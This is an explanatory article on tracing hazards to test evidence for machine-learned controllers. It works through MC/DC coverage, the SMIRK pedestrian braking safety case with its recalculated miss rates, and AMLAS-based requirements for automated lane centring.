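# Tracing hazards to test evidence for machine-learned controllers in safety-critical systems

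## How hazards are linked to tests in conventional software, and what a learned controller changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as a car's brakes or a pump that doses a drug. Engineers who write software for these systems record links between each hazard, meaning a system state or behaviour that can lead to harm, and the tests that address it. These links are called traceability. An assessor can follow them from a hazard to its tests, or from a test to its hazard. In conventional software, the links run through the code: a safety requirement controls the hazard, lines of code implement the requirement, and tests exercise those lines.

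A learned controller is a trained model whose output sets a control action or directly feeds one. An example is a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images and so triggers the brakes. Such a controller also runs on code, but the code is almost the same for a good model and a bad one. Whether the output is hazardous depends on the parameters learned in training and on the current input, so an assessor tracing a hazard to its tests learns little from the code that lies between them.

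### From a hazard to a line of code

Take a car with a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest object ahead and the speed at which the gap is shrinking. One hazard is that the car fails to brake for a person in its path. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, recommends a route from such a hazard to software. Sahar Kokaly of General Motors Canada sets out the steps in a short paper that Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2017) published in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, a volume of workshop proceedings. The team carries out a hazard analysis and risk assessment and derives safety goals from it. It refines the goals into functional safety requirements, then into technical ones that refer to particular components, and finally into separate requirements for software and hardware. For a single braking rule the shortened result looks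 like this:

- Hazard: the car does not brake for an object in its path.
- System safety requirement: the car shall brake whenever an object ahead is less than 20 metres away and the gap is shrinking.
- Software requirement SR-1: the function shall return "brake" if the distance is below 20 metres and the closing speed is above zero, and "do not brake" otherwise.

The word "otherwise" deals with a second hazard, braking for no reason in front of following traffic. The code is one line with a comment above it:

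```
# [SR-1]
brake = (distance < 20) and (closing_speed > 0)
```

In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) describe a typical trace in conventional software as a comment above a function, in which an engineer has typed a requirement number by hand. They explain that code may be unnecessary or do something unwanted if an engineer cannot name a requirement for it, and that a requirement with no code pointing to it is often one that somebody forgot to implement.

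Some experimental evidence supports keeping such links. In the same workshop proceedings, Patrick Mäder reports an experiment in which 71 people did real programming tasks, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The experiment measured the quality of programming, so it is only indirect evidence about the safety of a product.

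### Checking that no code lacks a requirement or a test

An engineer derives the tests from the requirement, SR-1, by picking inputs and writing down what the function should return for each. The engineer then measures structural coverage, which is how much of a program's code or decision logic the tests have exercised. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide for aviation software, insist that coverage is a way to measure tests, not to write them. Someone who writes tests by looking at the code tends to take the code's own behaviour as the right answer, and will never notice a requirement that nobody implemented.

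Coverage also checks in the other direction, from code to requirements. Suppose a programmer left a factory mode in the braking function, and this mode switches the brakes off when a certain flag is set. SR-1 does not mention the mode, so no test based on SR-1 will turn it on. The coverage report shows the lines that no test has run, and the team must then remove them or find the missing requirement and test against it. If the tests show that the intended functions work, and coverage shows that the tests reached all the code, the code is less likely to contain functions that nobody intended.

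DO-178B, the guidance for airborne software that DO-178C has since replaced, grades this check by how critical the software is. For levels A to C the tests must execute every statement. For levels A and B every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A, the most critical, requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false expression such as "distance < 20", and a decision is the whole expression that the conditions make up. MC/DC requires that the tests

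1. invoke every entry and exit point of the program,
2. make every decision and every condition take both outcomes, and
3. show for each condition that it independently affects the outcome of its decision.

For the braking rule, three tests suffice. Write A for "distance < 20" and B for "closing speed > 0".

| Test | Object | A | B | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m away, approaching at 5 m/s | true | true | brake |
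| 2 | 50 m away, approaching at 5 m/s | false | true | do not brake |
| 3 | 10 m away, receding at 5 m/s | true | false | do not brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A independently affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B. The fourth combination, a distant object that is moving away, is unnecessary. Tests 1 and 3 alone would make the decision true once and false once, which satisfies the weaker criterion for level B. But a faulty program that ignored the distance and braked for every approaching object would also pass those two tests, and would fail only test 2.

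MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. With two conditions, MC/DC saves only one test. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five avionics units, and two of those expressions had 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 independent conditions would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC can require as few as 37 tests.

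Tests that meet the criterion can still miss a wrong number. If a programmer typed 12 instead of 20, the code would pass all three tests, because 10 metres is below both numbers and 50 metres is above both. A careful tester would add cases just below and just above 20 metres, since SR-1 specifies that distance, and a reviewer could read the line and compare it with the requirement.

### The same function as a neural network

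Now replace the line of code with a small neural network. It takes the distance d in metres and the closing speed v in metres per second, passes them through two internal units, and combines the results into a score s:

h₁ = max(0, 20 − d)

h₂ = max(0, v)

s = h₁ + 2h₂ − 15, and the car brakes if s > 0.

Training would normally set the numbers in these formulas. The round values here only keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

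| Object | h₁ | h₂ | s | Network | SR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m, approaching at 5 m/s | 10 | 5 | 5 | brake | brake |
| 50 m, approaching at 5 m/s | 0 | 5 | −5 | do not brake | do not brake |
| 10 m, receding at 5 m/s | 10 | 0 | −5 | do not brake | do not brake |
| 18 m, approaching at 5 m/s | 2 | 5 | −3 | do not brake | brake |
| 50 m, approaching at 10 m/s | 0 | 10 | 5 | brake | do not brake |

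The network passes the three tests that were enough for the rule. The first test alone runs every arithmetic instruction, and the three together satisfy MC/DC on the network's code, even if the programmer writes each "max" as a separate branch. Yet the network produces the original hazard in the fourth row and the other hazard in the fifth. In both rows it performs the same additions and multiplications as in the tests it passed, only on different values.

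The mistyped 12 and the network's error both survived three tests, but only the mistyped 12 can be found by reading. The number 20 appears in the network's first unit, but it is not the distance at which the car brakes. The car brakes at 15 metres for an object closing at 5 m/s, at 9 metres for one closing at 2 m/s, and at any distance for one closing faster than 7.5 m/s. All the numbers jointly produce the behaviour that SR-1 specifies, so there is no single weight to attach the comment to.

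Measurements on larger networks agree with the toy example. *DeepXplore* (2017) tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, which included image recognition, driving and malware detection. Ten randomly picked inputs executed 100% of the code of every network but activated at most about a third of the internal units, and under 4% in the driving networks. Code coverage is therefore no guide to hazards in such networks, and *TensorFuzz* (2018) likewise rejects a naive count of branches as a measure for neural networks. These results do not show whether neuron coverage, the share of internal units activated, is a better guide.

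A network with two numeric inputs is a relatively easy case, because SR-1 states the right answer for every possible input and an engineer could check a fine grid of them. No requirement does this for camera images. DO-178C expects low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the source code without further information, and nobody can write those for "recognise a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Aravantinos and Diehl attribute this difficulty to the function rather than to neural networks as such. If engineers could break the task into precise sub-tasks, they could program those by hand and would hardly need a network.

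Changes are also harder to manage with a learned controller. Kokaly is interested in trace links because they show which parts of the safety argument a modification affects, so that the rest can be kept. An edit to the braking rule affects SR-1 and three tests. Retraining can change every weight at once, and then we can't use the links to justify skipping a rerun of any earlier test.

### Safety cases, operating conditions and two kinds of failure

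Traces become part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) of the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote templates for safety cases about autonomous systems. In their notation, a claim is an assertion about a property of the system, evidence is factual material such as a test report, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. The top claim is usually too vague to support directly with evidence, so the writer splits it into sub-claims until they are specific enough.

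For the hand-written rule, the top claim might be that the braking function is acceptably safe on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h. One sub-claim is that the requirements control every identified hazard, with the hazard analysis as evidence. A second is that the software meets the requirements, with the test results and the coverage report as evidence. A side claim has to justify why these two sub-claims are enough to support the top claim.

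Bloomfield and colleagues also include objections in the diagram, which they call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it. The object at 18 metres would rebut the second sub-claim for the network. Almost any input covers the network's code, which undercuts the coverage report even if nobody has yet found an object for which the car fails to brake.

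The phrase "dry city streets at up to 50 km/h" states the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which a system is designed to work. If the brakes take half a second to act and then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, which is firm braking on a dry road, the car needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, just inside the 20 metres of SR-1. From 108 km/h it needs about 71 metres. On a motorway, the car would therefore hit a stationary obstacle even though the rule did exactly what SR-1 requires and its tests all passed and covered every line of code.

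Road-vehicle engineers have separate standards for the two ways this function can cause harm. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a mistyped threshold. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems (quoted by Markus Borg in the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019). ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in what a system can do that cause a hazard even though nothing has broken. Examples are the 20-metre rule on a motorway and a camera that cannot pick out a person against low sun.

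The network's error at 18 metres partly fits both descriptions. It violates SR-1, as an ordinary bug would, but the processor computed every step correctly and no instruction is wrong. The second description fits a pedestrian detector better, because everyone expects it to miss some pedestrians and the argument is about how many and which. A safety case for a learned controller therefore relies heavily on the kind of evidence ISO 21448 deals with, which shows what the function can do under which conditions.

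### Where should a trace end?

In a 2017 paper in the proceedings edited by Antoniol and colleagues, Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán considered a manufacturer that traces the requirement to stop for crossing pedestrians to a deep learning component. They asked whether the link must continue to specific parts of the network or should instead go to training examples, such as a million images of crossing pedestrians. They named three candidate end points for future work: a "safety cage" around the opaque component, a model of the network that people can interpret, and the examples used for training and testing. In Greenyer and colleagues' report two years later, Borg raised the question again with a longer list of candidates, from the source code that calls the machine-learning library to the individual weights. He suspected that assessors might want several of these at once, because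 safety evidence tends to aim at exhaustiveness.

Aravantinos and Diehl gave a fuller answer by going through the documents that a conventional project delivers and looking for their equivalents in deep learning.

| Conventional project | Counterpart for a neural network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | The same |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training dataset, network architecture and learning configuration (loss function, learning rate, random seeds and so on) |
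| Source code | Hand-written code that runs the network, plus the weight values |
| High-level tests | Validation and test datasets, with no expectation that every case passes |
| Low-level tests | None |

The training data thus take the place of the detailed requirements, and each image should have a reason for being included. Linking every image directly to "shall recognise obstacles in an urban context" would be useless, because every image would have the same link. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a document between the images and the requirement, the domain coverage model, which divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image traces to a part and each part to the requirement. The division is too coarse to justify individual images if too many of them share one part, and too fine for the data to cover if a part has too few. They do not give numbers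 for "too many" or "too few".

For the weights and architecture, the paper abandons the attempt to explain the final product and proposes tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Each version of the network links to the previous version and to its own score on an agreed metric, so a reviewer can check that every step was an improvement. The paper concedes that a developer could defeat this by delivering only the last version and claiming it was the first attempt.

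SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl included the reviews as an appendix. One reviewer liked the tracing of versions but objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its requirements. The objection is right, and it applies to any trace that ends in training data. Such a trace can show that the team thought of roundabouts and collected pictures of them, but not how the network will behave at a roundabout that is not in the pictures.

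Bloomfield and colleagues make the same point more generally in Adelard's templates. They say a team can trace a functional requirement to training data, learning parameters and even test cases, but not to the elements of the model that implement it. The team can therefore show that the model handles individual examples correctly, but not that it meets the requirement in every case the requirement covers. With a hand-written rule, an engineer can reason from a few cases to the rest because the code shows which inputs it treats alike. For a learned controller, that inference needs other support. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest more tests for each requirement, narrower requirements that specify which cases the model can and cannot detect, and monitors that limit the effects of wrong outputs.

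### Four links to follow instead

The safety argument for a learned controller no longer rests on the code, so an assessor has to follow four links from a hazard to evidence about the controller. Later methods also cover much of this, including AMLAS, a six-stage procedure from the University of York for building the safety case of a learned component.

The link from hazard to requirement is the most familiar, because it depends more on the vehicle and its surroundings than on the kind of software. As with conventional software, it can fail when the analysis misses a hazard or when the requirement does not control the hazard, as with the 20-metre rule on a motorway.

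Next, the requirement has to be expressed as a number, because a pedestrian detector can't be required never to err. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend stating a threshold of acceptable performance, but warn that it is hard to relate such a threshold to risk. Safety engineers work with failures per hour or per year, whereas a model's score is the share of correct answers on a dataset, and perhaps only some of the wrong answers are dangerous. Missing one pedestrian in a thousand may be tolerable if each miss lasts for a single camera frame, but it is much worse if the same person stays undetected until the car reaches them.

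The chain then goes from the number to the test data. A score is meaningful only in relation to its test set. Engineers often deliberately fill test sets with rare and difficult situations, which helps them find faults but means that the measured error rate is not the rate to expect on the road. The overall score can also be good while performance is poor for children at dusk, if the test set contains few images of them.

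The last link runs from the data to real operation. A test set is a fixed sample of conditions that somebody foresaw, but streets keep changing after the car is sold. New kinds of vehicle appear, and pedestrians may behave differently once they know that a car brakes for them automatically. Evidence for this link has to come partly from records of what the system encountered in use and how it responded.

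## A pedestrian braking system with a published chain from hazard to test

SMIRK is an experimental emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022; journal version 2023), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for the system's learned component, along with the code, the trained model and 185 GB of labelled images. Markus Borg, the first author, had asked in 2017 where a trace into a neural network should end. He and his co-authors believe theirs is the first fully open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. Because the material is public, an outsider can follow the links from hazard to test result and redo the arithmetic, which in places leads to conclusions that are not in the paper.

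The system works in five steps:

1. A radar tracks objects ahead, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction.
2. If that time is below four seconds, the latest camera image goes to YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf neural network with about 7.5 million parameters, which draws a box around any pedestrian it detects.
3. If there is a box, a second network checks whether its contents resemble the training images. This is the out-of-distribution detector.
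4. Hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection survives these checks, the car brakes at full power.

The team kept the operational design domain easy so that it could finish a complete safety case. The domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. At 70 km/h, the car travels about 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements. A human driver remains in charge of the car.

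### The six stages of AMLAS

The team organised its evidence using Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues' (2021) *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS prescribes 34 artefacts, including documents, datasets, test results and the model itself. At the end of each of the six stages, the team fills in a template for part of the safety argument. The templates and completed arguments make up 12 of the artefacts, and the other 22 contain the material the arguments refer to.

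| Stage | Artefacts | What the SMIRK team supplied, besides the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | 7 | Descriptions of the system, the learned component and the operating domain; the car's safety requirement and the part of it that falls to the component |
| 2. Requirements | 4 | Twelve requirements for the component and the results of a formal inspection |
| 3. Data | 9 | Data requirements and their justification, three separate datasets, a log of how the team generated them, and checks on the result |
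| 4. Learning | 5 | The trained model, a log of design choices, and the developers' own test results |
| 5. Verification | 4 | Tests on unused images by engineers who had not developed the model |
| 6. Deployment | 5 | Simulated driving scenarios for the whole system, their results, and a log of known errors |

The stages can repeat. If a test fails in stage 5, the team may go back to collect more data or even reconsider a requirement.

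AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its top claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment, and the template includes an explicit assumption that somebody else has derived those requirements correctly. Hawkins and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as an input to the method. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, draws a similar boundary on its *SMIRK* project page. The safety case deals with the problems that machine learning introduces, and the developers assume that everything around the component complies with ISO 26262.

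### From two hazards to twelve requirements

The hazard analysis, a workshop with all the organisations involved, produced two hazards. A missed pedestrian is very severe, but the team rated it as highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, which means braking for something that is not a pedestrian, can also be fatal, and here the driver has almost no chance to intervene. One requirement for the car covers both: it shall start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. "If" addresses the missed pedestrian and "only if" addresses ghost braking. The requirement then splits into two chains:

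- Missed pedestrian: the component shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the time to collision is under four seconds. Within 50 metres, it shall miss at most 7%.
- Ghost braking: the component shall reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. Within 80 metres, there shall be at most 0.1% false positives per image, or one in a thousand images.

The second chain's hazard concerns objects that are not pedestrians, but its remedy detects a slightly different set, objects that are unlike the training data. The two sets are the same only if every real pedestrian resembles the people in the training images. If a pedestrian doesn't, the detector can't distinguish that person from another unfamiliar object, such as a pyramid.

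Four more performance requirements set an accuracy of 93% within 80 metres, a limit on repeated misses in consecutive images, a maximum position error of 50 centimetres and a minimum speed of ten images per second. Another four requirements concern robustness, and none of them sets a numerical target. The component must work in all situations within the domain, and for pedestrians in any upright pose and of any size and appearance. The team added size and appearance after a Fagan inspection, a formal review in which several people check a document independently and then compare their findings.

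The numbers in the other requirements mostly came from earlier publications. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance, where it only illustrates what a performance requirement looks like, and modelled the limits on misses and false positives on a 2019 paper. They report that they validated the 93% in a feasibility study and in system tests. This shows that the target is achievable in the simulator, but not that the remaining 7% is a tolerable risk. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the developers of AMLAS, gives a worked example about stop signs that starts from the number of missed signs that would be acceptable per 1,000 miles. It then considers how many signs a car passes and how many images it takes of each, and arrives at correct detection in 95% of images within 80 metres,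 although it does not show the calculation. SMIRK has no such step, so the weakest part of its chain is the derivation of numerical targets from hazards.

### From requirements to images

AMLAS asks for data requirements under four headings. SMIRK has 20 of them, including these:

- Relevant data match the conditions of use. Every SMIRK image must show a road within the domain, from the position of the car's own camera.
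- Complete data cover the range of those conditions. The images must include all types of pedestrian in the domain, speeds from standing still to 15 km/h and distances from 10 to 100 metres.
- Balanced data contain enough of each group that matters. SMIRK considers gender and age. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, whose training data came from men in 93.6% of cases.
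- Accurate data have correct labels. The box around a pedestrian must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does.

A traceability matrix links the 12 component requirements to the data requirements. The 7% limit on misses, for example, is linked to only one data requirement, that the data include all types of pedestrian. The limits on repeated misses and on speed are not linked to any. The matrix also has only 19 columns for the 20 data requirements. It omits the requirement that the data contain both positive and negative examples, meaning images with and without a pedestrian.

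Scripts in the simulator then generated the images. The simulator's catalogue has eight pedestrian figures, and each appears in the same 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928. In 560 of the 616, the figure crosses the road from the left or the right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, it walks towards or away from the car at one of four speeds and seven positions across the road. Five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, represent objects that should not trigger the brakes, with 20 scenarios each. The car is stationary while the camera records these images.

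The completeness requirement calls for a pedestrian who stands still, but none of the 4,928 scenarios contains one, because the slowest of the four pedestrian speeds is 1 metre per second. Borg and colleagues consider the requirement fulfilled because the boxes around the pedestrians vary in shape, which indicates different arm and leg positions. The omission may matter little for a network that judges one image at a time, but the matrix does not show that standing pedestrians are missing.

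The team divided the figures and shapes among three datasets:

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business-casual woman, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The simulated images vary so little that using the same pedestrian figure in two datasets would have made the test too easy. Keeping the figures separate is therefore a strength of the design, but it also means that the network learned what a pedestrian is from three adults. The three datasets together meet the requirement to include all types of pedestrian, but the training images alone do not. The verification set has 208,884 images but only three pedestrians, which is a small sample for testing how the system copes with different people.

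### What the out-of-distribution detector changed

Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that did not help develop the model, led the verification. They compared the network's box with the correct box by dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered. A result of at least 0.5 counted as a correct detection, and a lower one as a false positive. A badly drawn box around a real pedestrian therefore counted as a false positive, even though braking would have been the right response. If the network drew no box around a pedestrian, that counted as a miss.

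The out-of-distribution detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It was trained on the development images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK stretches the contents of the pedestrian box to a fixed shape, passes them through the autoencoder and rejects the detection if the mean squared error exceeds 0.004. It skips this check for objects closer than 10 metres, where the autoencoder proved unreliable.

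| Requirement | Limit in the test | YOLOv5s alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 330 (0.21%) | 23 (0.015%) |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

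On its own, YOLOv5s fails the limit for ghost braking. With the autoencoder, the system meets all four limits in the table, and the independent verification concluded that SMIRK fulfils its requirements. But the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres is almost 18 times as high as before. (One table in the paper prints 2,972 for these misses, but the number of correct detections supports 2,927.)

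The last row needs a correction. As written, the requirement is that 99% of sequences be free of repeated misses, so at most 1% can fail, but the verification used a limit of 3%. The system with the autoencoder had a failure rate of 2.3%, which is within the limit used in the test but above the one in the specification.

The improvement in ghost braking is larger than it appears from the table. The verification set contains 1,000 images from the cube and pyramid scenarios, and YOLOv5s on its own reported a pedestrian 456 times in these images. Neither figure is in the paper, but both can be calculated by subtracting the results for the three pedestrians from the totals. The published rate of 0.21% looks small because pedestrians appear in 97% of the images. The limit is weak for the same reason. Within 80 metres it would permit 158 false positives, all of which could occur in the few images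 of shapes. The autoencoder rejected every shape. The remaining false positives were pedestrians in inaccurate boxes, and braking for them would not be ghost braking.

The autoencoder increases the number of misses by 2,762 whether one counts the whole set, the images within 80 metres or only those within 50, so all the added misses involve pedestrians within 50 metres, where the car has the least room to stop. The paper reports separate results for men, women and children, but the verification set contains only one figure from each group. The last column below was calculated by subtraction and does not appear in the paper.

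| Figure | Missed by YOLOv5s alone | Missed with autoencoder | Added misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

The construction worker accounts for 92% of the added misses. Across all distances, his miss rate rises from 0.08% to 3.75%. The paper gives no separate count for him within 50 metres, but he acts out the same scenarios as the businesswoman, so he should appear in about half of the adult images at that range. If so, SMIRK misses him in about 8.4% of the images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit.

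The system still passes because the limit applies to all three figures pooled. Each figure supplies roughly a third of the images within 50 metres, so SMIRK could miss one figure in 21% of its images and still meet the 7% limit if it never missed the other two. Borg and colleagues did check the limits separately for children, whom they call the most troublesome group. Children passed easily, with a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres, and most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the range of the requirements. The paper does not discuss the construction worker. Its requirement that the component identify pedestrians of any appearance covers him, but it sets no number, so nobody can say at what point SMIRK violates it. Paterson and colleagues avoid this problem in the stop-sign example by requiring the same performance threshold across every listed range of rain, fog,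 glare and damage to the sign. Applying the 7% limit to each figure in SMIRK would probably have exposed the failure.

The autoencoder may reject him because his work clothes look unlike anything in the development images. However, the child and the businesswoman were also absent from those images, and the autoencoder rejected them far less often.

When SMIRK rejects an object, it does not brake and relies on the driver. That is safe for a pyramid, but for a pedestrian it is the first hazard. SMIRK also keeps treating a rejected object as an anomaly, whatever later images show, so one wrong rejection before braking starts can switch off the protection for the rest of the encounter. The test results suggest that misses come in runs. The number of five-image sequences with at least two misses rises from 201 to 3,499, and isolated misses would not have increased that number.

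Accepting some more missed pedestrians to prevent ghost braking is reasonable in principle, because the hazard analysis rated ghost braking as much harder for the driver to control. But the safety case does not specify how many more misses are acceptable for each ghost braking prevented. The counts can't determine this either, because the proportion of pedestrians to other objects would be quite different on a real road. The developers' own tests also made the increase in misses look minor. On the internal test set, the autoencoder cut false positives within 80 metres from 444 to 13 and added only 20 missed pedestrians within 50 metres. The full extent of the problem became visible only on the verification set, which introduced a man in different clothes.

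### Tests of the whole car

The last tests ran all the parts together in the simulator, now with a moving car. The team described each scenario by six properties: the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and crossing angle, and the car's speed. These give 2,430 combinations, which the team reduced to 25 scenarios using pairwise testing, a method that aims to include every pair of values at least once. Another 13 scenarios contain shapes. The team then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

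Borg and colleagues claim complete pairwise coverage, but 25 scenarios are too few for that. Six figures and five crossing angles alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them. The construction worker appears in four scenarios. He never walks straight towards or away from the car, and he never stands still, although standing in the road is an ordinary situation for a road worker.

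In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK began to brake at the first image after the time to collision fell below four seconds. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before hitting the pedestrian. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before impact. That is surprisingly little braking given that the car and the pedestrian took about a second to meet, and the paper does not explain it.

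Both collisions count as passed tests because the car is required only to start braking, not to avoid the pedestrian. This is partly fair, since no system can prevent every collision with someone who appears 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 58 km/h, and a missed detection would be a different fault from a lack of room. Still, the chain ends with evidence about the component's behaviour, and the harm that the hazard analysis started from occurs in two tests that the component passed.

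SMIRK also braked for the construction worker in all four of his scenarios and in the four with random changes. This is consistent with the image results, because even if the autoencoder suppressed the brakes in 8% of encounters with him, SMIRK would still brake in all eight scenarios about half the time. No ghost braking occurred in any of the scenarios with shapes.

### What the developers learned, and how far the evidence reaches

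The first lesson Borg and colleagues give concerns negative examples. A camera on a real street records bins, dogs, signs and shadows without anyone planning it, whereas objects appear in the simulator only if a script puts them there, and the background hardly changes apart from drifting clouds. Only 0.23% of the development images contain a cylinder, yet the team found these images essential for teaching YOLOv5s to distinguish pedestrians from shapes. They consider how to specify negative examples for simulated data an open question. Unfortunately, the data requirement on this point is the one missing from the matrix. The autoencoder's success against ghost braking was shown with only a few plain geometric shapes, and there is little reason to assume that it would reject a dog or a road sign equally well.

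The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. That version showed promise in recognising nightfall or heavy fog, conditions in which SMIRK should not operate, but it could not pick out the shapes because they were small compared with the background. The final version examines only the pedestrian box. It rejects the shapes, but without the surroundings it loses the first version's potential to recognise nightfall or fog.

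The team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what a false positive is. The developers found it hard to accept that a detected pedestrian could be one, and they eventually reserved "false positive" for the network and used "ghost braking" for the car. To select the best version of the network during training, the team replaced YOLOv5's default score, which gives most of the weight to very precise bounding boxes, with a simpler measure that is easier to explain to an assessor. They decided against including fairness between groups of pedestrians in the score.

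The most important limitation is that training images, verification images and system tests all come from one simulator. An error in how it renders people would affect all three, and no test in the chain could reveal it. Borg and colleagues had earlier found that very similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in two simulators. They also gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes another, much simpler one, and acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system results. They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car and the data and deployment stages to change the most. RISE forbids any use of SMIRK in a real vehicle.

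The industrial partners were also reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and legal discussions threatened to stall the project. The team therefore largely removed the records of which partner had contributed what, and accepts that this weakens the study. As a result, an assessor can trace a requirement to its test but often can't find out which company did the work.

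Borg and colleagues conclude that they have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that the learned component is safe within its domain. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the chain is complete enough for a reader to find an unprotected construction worker, a relaxed limit and a missing standing pedestrian. A summary score would not have revealed any of these errors. They remain in the safety case because nobody reported them during its own inspections, an independent verification or peer review. Even with good links, reviewers have to follow them to find such errors.

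Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has been applied in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace, and has influenced guidance for defence, healthcare and automotive use, though they developed the method and so are not neutral judges of its success. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations monitor and document models in use, and found that existing tools rarely connect monitoring data from operation with records of how the model was made and with the evidence for compliance. The review's two screeners often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so the selection is somewhat arbitrary. SMIRK has the same gap, because its autoencoder makes a decision about every detected pedestrian beyond 10 metres, but the error log in the safety case comes entirely from development and testing.

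## Automated lane centring: turning a hazard rate into accuracy requirements

SMIRK's weakest step was getting from hazards to numerical targets. Researchers at the University of York, including several developers of AMLAS, have attempted that step for automated lane centring. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives minimum values for a neural network's accuracy, recall and precision from a permitted rate of lane departures. A literature survey from earlier that year, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), found few concrete methods for tracing requirements into learned components.

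Automated lane centring steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. A neural network finds the lane markings in each camera image, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller sets the steering angle. The car in the example is 1.8 metres wide and drives at a constant 31 metres per second (112 km/h) on a US highway with lanes 3.7 metres wide. When it is centred, it has 0.95 metres to spare on each side.

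### From a lane departure to a run of bad frames

The hazard is that the car leaves its lane or collides with something. Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the requirement that controls it into smaller ones:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The car's estimated sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row; the permitted probability of breaking this limit is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
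| Perception | The tracker shall not extrapolate for more than 0.94 s |
| Learned component | Fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detected marking |
| Model | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, mean squared error of detected markings below 0.66 m |

When the network finds no markings in the current image, the tracker extrapolates them from earlier images. The limits of 0.94 seconds and 94 frames imply a camera running at 100 frames per second. The 143 frames therefore last 1.43 seconds, and the car travels 44 metres in that time. If the controller centres the car on an estimate that is wrong by 0.66 metres, the car is still 0.29 metres from the edge of the lane.

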